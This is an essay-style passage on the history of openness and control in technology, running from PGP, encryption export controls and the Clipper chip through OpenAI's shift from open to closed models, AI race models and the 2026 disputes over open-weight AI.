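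Hellman explained his reasons at the time in a memo to Stanford's lawyer. He wrote that businesses needed to protect their computers and that there was a remote danger of "police state type surveillance". He later admitted that ego had played a part, because he had thought he would never have more influence on society. His view of himself changed when he saw a documentary in which the scientists who built the atomic bomb explained why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He decided that they had found reasons for what they already wanted to do, and that he had done the same, although he still thought most of his choices had been right.

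### Zimmermann gives away PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, used published mathematics to write Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people encrypt email on their own computers. He sent it to a couple of friends to distribute, and it reached the internet on 6 June 1991. After that, nobody could recall the copies, just as nobody can recall the weights of an open AI model after their release.

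Zimmermann says in *Why I Wrote PGP* that a clause in Senate Bill 266, an anti-crime bill, prompted him to publish PGP. The clause called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed it. It was not binding, and Congress dropped it soon afterwards, but Zimmermann wanted PGP in circulation before such software became illegal. He argued that governments had opened paper letters only in important cases because it took so much work, but a computer could scan everyone's email. If everybody used encryption, he argued, nobody would attract suspicion by using it, and a ban would be politically harder.

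Zimmermann was less open about how far he wanted PGP to spread. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, written while he was under criminal investigation, says only that the program was published in the United States and spread as free software usually does. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, admits that he had wanted it to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments. Saying so earlier would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. Because he had this reason to stay silent, his later account deserves less suspicion than most motives announced decades afterward.

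US law classed strong encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers. US Customs became interested in Zimmermann soon after he released a much improved version of PGP in September 1992. The criminal investigation began in 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose heard the case for more than a year. The government dropped the case in early 1996 without giving a reason. By then, press coverage had made PGP far better known.

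### Code on paper

The export rules covered software on a disk but, in practice, not the same software printed in a book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete *source code*, the human-readable text of a program, in a typeface that scanners could easily recognise. The State Department had not cleared the book for export, but international distributors sold it anyway, according to a post from the University of Bremen, *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995). Diffie and Landau suggest the book may help explain why the government dropped its case against Zimmermann.

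Two years later, activists took the code of a new version to Norway in 12 printed volumes, totaling 6,000 pages, and scanned them. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quoted Ståle Schumacher, one of the activists, as saying that Zimmermann's company had "no part in this". But in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020), Gene Hoffman, then a manager at the company, says he packed a box of the books and gave it to a fellow activist, who sent it abroad by FedEx. The two men may have been describing different boxes. Hoffman also credits the books with getting encryption taken off the munitions list, but the government had already done that in December 1996.

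The buyers of Khan's centrifuge drawings needed years of practice to make the machines work. Anyone who scanned PGP's code correctly could turn it into a working program in an afternoon and study the code to learn how to write another. Robert Morris, a retired NSA cryptographer, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the spread of those skills had particularly worried the agency.

### What the courts decided

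Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence even for the academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and later that the export rules were a *prior restraint*, a form of censorship that requires permission before publication. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The court objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any ground, that applications referred to the president had no deadline for a decision, and that no judge could review the final decision.

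That opinion is no longer law. The court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. In 2003 she ruled against Bernstein because he lacked standing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Government lawyers had promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes Patel as saying that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". She left open whether the new rules were constitutional.

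Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, won a narrower ruling that still stands. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court did not strike down the export rules. It said national security could outweigh free speech and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the amended rules.

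### Weak keys

The government offered software companies a compromise in 1992, the year before it began investigating Zimmermann. The NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, to quickly approve exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits. A *bit* is a single 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

The export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where people could legally use any strength. Diffie and Landau report that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse one, so many companies put weak encryption in everything. Diffie and Landau argue that by the 1990s officials valued the controls at least as much for weakening encryption at home as for keeping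 it from foreigners.

The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and businesses had used since the 1970s, had 56-bit keys. The NSA had tried to persuade IBM, which designed DES, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1998 a government witness told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting a single DES message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI didn't have those resources, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998).

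That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil liberties group usually called EFF, showed that nobody needed 14,000 computers. It had built a machine for less than $250,000, an ordinary personal computer attached to a large array of custom chips, which tried 88 billion keys a second. The machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. At the same speed, trying every key of a given length would take:

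| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72,000 trillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A trillion of these machines would still need more than 100 million years to try every 128-bit key. Lengthening a key adds almost no computation for the user, but each added bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker must search. So once strong ciphers were public, the agencies could not restore their old advantage by buying more computers.

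### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would allow strong encryption while still letting the government listen in. The NSA designed the chip for telephones and other devices, and it used 80-bit keys. Like Atoms for Peace, the proposal offered people a technology on condition that the government could check how they used it.

Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the built-in key. Police with legal authority to tap the call would record the block, get the two halves from the agencies, decrypt the call's key and listen. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block.

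Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that this check was easy to fool. The receiving chip could not read most of the block, so it tested only a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. The checksum had 16 bits, so it had only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed. The user could then make a call with strong encryption, and the police would recover a useless key.

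*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) argues that Clipper would have failed anyway. It required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and the store of keys would have been a tempting target for spies. Criminals also had little reason to buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. AT&T, Blaze's own employer, was the only company that ever released a full product based on Clipper.

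### Why the government gave way

In 1996 a National Academies panel, most of whose members had access to classified information, told Congress that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended letting companies export DES products easily. At the end of that year the government transferred most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, but the staff who had refused licences moved with it. For the next two years companies could export DES if they promised to develop products with a spare key for the government. Officials dropped that condition in September 1998. A year later Vice-President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer matter much.

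The Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Revisions to Encryption Items* (14 January 2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers abroad once the products had passed a technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code on the internet as long as they told the bureau.

The court cases did more to shape this retreat than to cause it. After losing the Bernstein appeal in May 1999, the government said its rules remained in full effect. But the Supreme Court might have struck down the controls on source code altogether, and the new rule gave the government grounds to have the case dismissed. Fear of losing probably explains why the rule treated published code so leniently.

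Foreign competition weakened the case for controls. By December 1997, DES was available in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. To limit this competition, the United States persuaded its partners in a 33-country export-control agreement in 1998 to set a common 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption. Then reports appeared that an American-led surveillance network, Echelon, was intercepting European commercial communications, and European governments came to see encryption as protection against the United States.

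EFF's machine broke DES, so 56-bit keys no longer worked as a compromise. The government lifted its restrictions on exporting 56-bit encryption two months later, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers' computers broke DES again in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

Commerce was probably the main reason the administration loosened the export controls. Shops and banks needed encryption to do business on the internet, and American software companies were losing foreign customers who wanted keys longer than 40 or 56 bits. A bill to loosen the controls had already passed all five House committees that dealt with it. By changing its own rules, the administration avoided a law that would have limited its powers. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, and the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial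 software with good security.

Zimmermann overstates his part when he says that PGP "ignited" the fight. By 1991 the controls could no longer keep strong encryption from a determined individual. But most people used the software that came with their computers, and the controls still restricted the large companies that made it. Without PGP, online business would probably have forced the same relaxation of the controls within a few years. PGP did give dissidents and human rights workers strong encryption sooner. By Zimmermann's own account, it helped evacuate 8,000 civilians during the Kosovo conflict.

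### Weak keys outlive the rules

Strong encryption spread slowly even after it was legal to export. Inman later said that the NSA had overestimated the danger, because for years there was "a supply but no demand". Encryption became nearly universal only when companies built it into their products so that users did not have to think about it. In 2016, WhatsApp finished encrypting messages for more than a billion users. In early 2017, encrypted pages made up half of all pages loaded in Firefox for the first time.

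In the 1990s, web software had to support weak, export-grade encryption so that American sites could talk to foreign browsers, and many servers still accepted it 15 years after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this. An attacker between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the site offered a 512-bit export-grade RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a flaw. (RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys because they can be broken by factoring a number, which is faster than trying every key.) The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing time.

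Two months later researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Many of them relied on the same prime number, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations and then break each connection in about a minute. The US government had intended the weakness for foreigners, but it also exposed Americans, long after officials had stopped asking for it.

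### A shield that criminals can also use

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. It doesn't help its holder to invade a country or shut a competitor out of a market, and one person's use of it doesn't make anyone else's messages less safe. It becomes more useful as it spreads, because each user has more people to exchange encrypted messages with. A million new users of PGP create no danger comparable to that of Bostrom's cheap microorganism, which becomes more dangerous with every new holder.

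The main exception is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Public-key encryption makes this crime far more effective because the criminals put only the public key in the program. The victim can't find the private key needed to recover the files by analyzing the program.

Criminals have also gained private communication, and police have complained since the 1990s that they are losing access to evidence. Early figures gave this complaint little support. Blaze notes that American investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could usually find the unencrypted message, or the key, on somebody's computer. The big messaging services have since begun encrypting everything by default, so the problem is certainly larger now. But the FBI weakened its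 case in 2018 when it admitted that it had greatly overstated the number of locked phones it could not open.

Police have had some of their best results by breaking into devices. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers, and read messages as people sent them. By mid-2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. This approach works against chosen targets, but it takes skill and money that a local detective trying to unlock one phone may not have.

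The alternative is to build in a way for the authorities to get access, but this can let in other people too. A 1994 US law required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several of those companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. US security officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

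European governments have kept pressing for access to encrypted data. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide a way into cloud backups that even Apple could not read. Apple instead withdrew this encryption feature from British customers in February. In August the US government said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, which would have covered Americans' data too. But by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. In the European Union, a 2022 proposal could have forced messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse. Member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025. By then the European Commission had promised a plan for 2026 on police access to encrypted data.

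These disputes concern a handful of large companies because those companies now supply most people's encryption. Apple could take strongly encrypted backups away from a whole country by changing its service, but nobody could take away PGP like that, because British users can still download it and run it themselves.

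## OpenAI's founding promise to keep AI out of one owner's hands

In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI promised to share AI as capable as a human being. This would be far harder to build than PGP, which one programmer working at home could write and give away. Less than two years later, the founders were planning for hardware that might cost billions of dollars.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, a software engineer, became chief technology officer. The company said it would encourage its staff to publish papers and code, would share any patents "with the world", and would see that AI was "as broadly and evenly distributed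 as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced a version of this last phrase that ended "as is possible safely", but the text now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

### A rival to Google

The founders' private emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies, and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for this, but he clearly believed it. Unlike Hall's 1997 statement, these emails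 record the fear of monopoly at the time people were acting on it.

Altman planned to build the technology first and then share it. In June 2015 he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Even before the announcement, he proposed bylaws requiring researchers to get the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity.

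In public the founders put more weight on there being many AIs. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether their work would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought it far more dangerous for one person to have an AI that nothing could counteract. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a similar answer for Wired, saying that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. Both answers assume that defence is about as easy as attack, but neither man argued for that assumption.

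### Alexander's objection

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He worried more about careless developers than about Dr. Evil. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the easier job, but Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join him. If Dr. Good publishes his work before he finishes testing, however, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Full openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide when the AI is switched on.

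The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman within weeks or months, leaving no time for other people's AI systems to act as a check. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control, so a mistake in its goals may be impossible to correct later. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach would make sense if progress were slow and AI were easy to control.

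Alexander also doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible. He argued that governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and that the United States "mostly failed to press its advantage" when it alone had the bomb. Both precedents are less reassuring than he suggested. The American arsenal of 1945–49 was too small to show what a monopolist with plenty of bombs would do, and the government sued to break up Bell in 1949 but did not succeed until 1984. His better argument was that even a bad ruler is preferable to extinction.

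Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who was campaigning for open AI, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to need large computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral would need those resources as well as a download. AI has since improved over years rather than in a single month, which is closer to the case in which Alexander thought openness reasonable, though a faster stage could still come later.

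On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email that cited Alexander's essay. Sutskever replied within the hour that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

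Three weeks earlier, Levy had published Altman's assurance that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Brockman was more candid in his draft for Wired, where he acknowledged that OpenAI might hold back a potentially dangerous technology.

### From papers to products

Money became a problem almost at once. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments because Musk thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. But the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024).

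In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk how AI research had changed. A big cluster of computers had once allowed a laboratory to run more experiments, but not larger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. New methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000. He thought the hardware for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", even though it had been founded to prevent such an advantage.

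That summer the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company and argued over who would run it. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would "change quickly" as the board grew. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", though OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, whether DeepMind's or his. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, and he left the board in February 2018.

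OpenAI's founders had spoken of distributing AI itself, but in the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to distribute the benefits broadly. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

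It closed its models step by step:

| Date | What OpenAI released or withheld |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | Announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but published only a small version, citing the risk of fake news and spam |
| November 2019 | Published the full GPT-2 after releasing two intermediate sizes, having found no strong evidence of misuse |
| June 2020 | Offered GPT-3 only through its own paid service |
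| March 2023 | Released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design, training data or compute |
| August 2025 | Published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, while its strongest models stayed closed |

The delay in releasing GPT-2 did little to keep it secret. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

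In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and dropped the cap on profits. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the board but held only about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

### Why it closed

The cost of compute best explains why OpenAI changed its corporate form. The emails about computing clusters came before the plans for a company, and Musk, who later sued over the change, agreed that the funding was far too small. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in December 2018.

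Safety was a sincere reason for OpenAI to share less, since the founders discussed it in private before they had anything to sell. It explains OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 fairly well, but it is a rather poor explanation for the secrecy about GPT-4, whose size would have been more useful for Google to know than for a fraudster. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in its technical report, and Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, although he had planned since 2016 to share less.

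Competition had also been a concern earlier. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a poorly funded laboratory doing open research might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy each advance and run it at a larger scale. The return to open weights in 2025 also had a commercial side. It came seven months after the Chinese company DeepSeek won wide attention with a free model, and Altman conceded at the time that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. So safety gave OpenAI a reason to become closed eventually, but the timing depended largely on its need for money and pressure from rivals.

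Musk sued in 2024. His two claims were that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and had enriched themselves unjustly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jurors decided he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The judge adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

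According to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission. OpenAI's victory is therefore not evidence either way about whether it kept its promise.

### Open early, closed late

Bostrom had described this path in his 2017 analysis. He thought almost any openness was good in the short run, because free software and published ideas let more people use what already exists. Openness also attracts talented researchers, who want to build a reputation by publishing, which was Sutskever's point about recruitment. Bostrom saw the danger near the end of the race, when equal access to ideas keeps rivals so close that none will accept a safeguard that slows its system. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead can choose the safe one.

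A laboratory might therefore publish early, when its ideas would have leaked out anyway, and close later. Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can go back on its openness, that openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI, which undermines one of the main reasons for being open, preventing a monopoly. A binding promise could help, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to rush. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals at every stage, as long as it did not give away too much else.

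### The race model

Bostrom's worry about close races draws on a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

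A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, where neither knows how capable anyone is, suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it on average and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams cut.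 They keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

With five teams, each would have won only one time in five, so the loss from the same cut is just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

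More information raises the chance of disaster in this example. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead over the second team allows. The chance of disaster is then 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

Extra teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and skill matters a great deal (*µ* = 5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

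The model doesn't include openness, but one can add it roughly. If published research halves the range of capabilities, *µ* falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk with two uninformed teams rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But sharing might also reduce enmity between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues list as a way to make the race safer. They also list merging teams, which OpenAI would be doing if it kept its promise to stop competing and help a rival.

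The model measures only the risk of disaster, so a winner who builds a working AI and uses it to dominate everyone else counts as a success. That outcome worried OpenAI's founders most, but their fear enters the model only as enmity, *e*. Musk's opinion of DeepMind implies an *e* close to 1, the model's highest value. Teams take the greatest risks at that value, because a team convinced that its rival would be a tyrant has a reason to be careless itself.

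Later models change some of these results. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), modeled a race in which teams pay for their research whether they win or lose. Only the most competitive teams then enter, so the number of teams probably stays small however much anyone publishes. The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), varied how long the race lasts. When a developer can win quickly, those who ignore safety win and society is worse off. In a long race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, so strict safety rules for everyone can do harm.

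### One more competitor

An early critic argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that founding OpenAI had created the danger it was meant to prevent. In the critic's view, OpenAI had given DeepMind a reason to hurry by becoming a credible rival, and its published results had helped others compete. Later events mostly bear this out. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within five months Google had merged its two AI laboratories to move faster.

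OpenAI probably made it less likely that Google would be the only owner of advanced AI. It is hard to say how much less likely, because Google's lead was never secure. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. That year Sutskever estimated that Google's Brain laboratory had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000. Even without OpenAI, some other rich company would probably have caught up within a few years.

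OpenAI caught up with Google by competing with money from Microsoft, not by giving its technology away. As a result, AI had several owners instead of the one OpenAI's founders had feared, though still far fewer than the "everyone" of their first interviews. Those owners can check one another to some extent, since customers and staff can move between them. But each also has a rival close behind, and Bostrom expected safety to suffer under those conditions.

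## Open-weight AI models and the dispute over concentrated power

While OpenAI was closing its models, other companies began letting anyone download theirs. Meta released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot later released models that came close to the best American ones. In the summer of 2026, American companies and officials argued over whether such releases prevented the concentration of power or made dangerous tools too widely available.

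### Why companies gave their models away

Meta intended the first Llama for approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta then made the next versions available to almost anyone. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open-source AI would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as Fortune (2025) reported.

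He gave commercial reasons in the same post. Selling access to models was not Meta's business, and he did not want the company to depend on a rival's closed AI as its apps had depended on Apple's phones. Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land. Giving a model away costs Meta little revenue and hurts rivals that sell access to theirs.

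Meta's conduct in 2026 helps separate these motives. In April it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new research laboratory, as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes Muse Spark as a clean break with Llama. On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

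In October Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Days later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced the release of an older model's weights, with limits on commercial use. Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta to build up the laboratory, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). If Meta mainly wanted to prevent a monopoly, publishing its best model would help most. Publishing a weaker one still puts pressure on rivals' prices.

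DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought keeping a model closed would hold off competitors only briefly, while publishing earned respect and attracted talented staff. He also said DeepSeek's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

That embargo may have pushed Chinese companies towards openness. A company with few chips may be able to train a model but not serve it to millions of foreign customers. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips, while the developer gains users and a reputation. Customers who would never send their data to a Chinese server can run the model themselves. But the embargo can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba faces it too and did not release the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3-Max,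 when it launched the model in 2025. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it has more to gain from selling access.

Governments and companies also want the world to build on their country's models. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, hopes that American open-source AI will become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Wang wants the centre of open development to stay in the United States and would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's model. This resembles Atoms for Peace more than Hall's leak, since the aim is to gain influence by sharing the technology while keeping the American lead.

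### What a recipient gets with the weights

The Soviet Union needed four years to turn Fuchs's design into a bomb, largely because its engineers had to make the plutonium first. Someone who downloads an AI model receives the finished product and, with the right hardware, can use it the same day.

A model's weights reveal little about how the developer made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A recipient can run the model, copy it and train it further, but can't rebuild it from scratch. Fuchs, by contrast, gave the Soviet Union information rather than a finished bomb. Once Soviet physicists had built one bomb from it, they knew how to build more and how to design better ones. Some AI developers, including DeepSeek, also publish papers on their methods, which give competitors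 part of the design.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up 816 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Meta says that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes each, can hold it. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights to produce each token, or fragment of a word, so the computer must read about 42 gigabytes from memory per token. At the chip's top speed of 1,200 gigabytes a second, that allows about 29 tokens a second (1,200 ÷ 42), or perhaps twice that if both machines read at once. This is fast enough for one person but far too slow for a company serving a million customers.

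Anyone can download the largest open models, but most people who want to use them have to rent someone else's computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

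### The suspension of Fable 5

A US order of 12 June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for every customer, giving supporters of open weights their best example. The White House had pointed out a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed its severity, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026). Officials responded with export controls. The models returned after nearly three weeks by Axios' count, or about two by Fortune's estimate.

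Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of his own AI company, compared the order to a ban on the printing press (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He accepted restrictions for safety, but not "blocking the spread of knowledge". Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks, a company that helps others build and run their own AI systems, faulted Anthropic itself for changing a model's behaviour without telling users, which it reversed after criticism. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to make it.

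The British government began studying how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Britain had reason to worry, because in June a government used a company's control of its models to shut out the citizens of allied countries. The more common fear is that an AI company will abuse its monopoly itself. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reported that the restrictions had led many businesses and governments to speed up their efforts to secure access to AI. DeepLearning.AI sells courses to people who build with AI.

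### The letter of 24 July and Amodei's answer

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It scored near the top of industry tests at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A week later, a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and copied from American models to build it (Stan 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

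Officials were already considering restrictions on Chinese open models when Microsoft published an open letter on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed it by 2 August. The signatories argued that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that customers who ran their own models could not be locked into one supplier. They acknowledged that nobody can withdraw model weights after release, but said that defenders against AI-assisted hacking needed models as capable as the attackers'.

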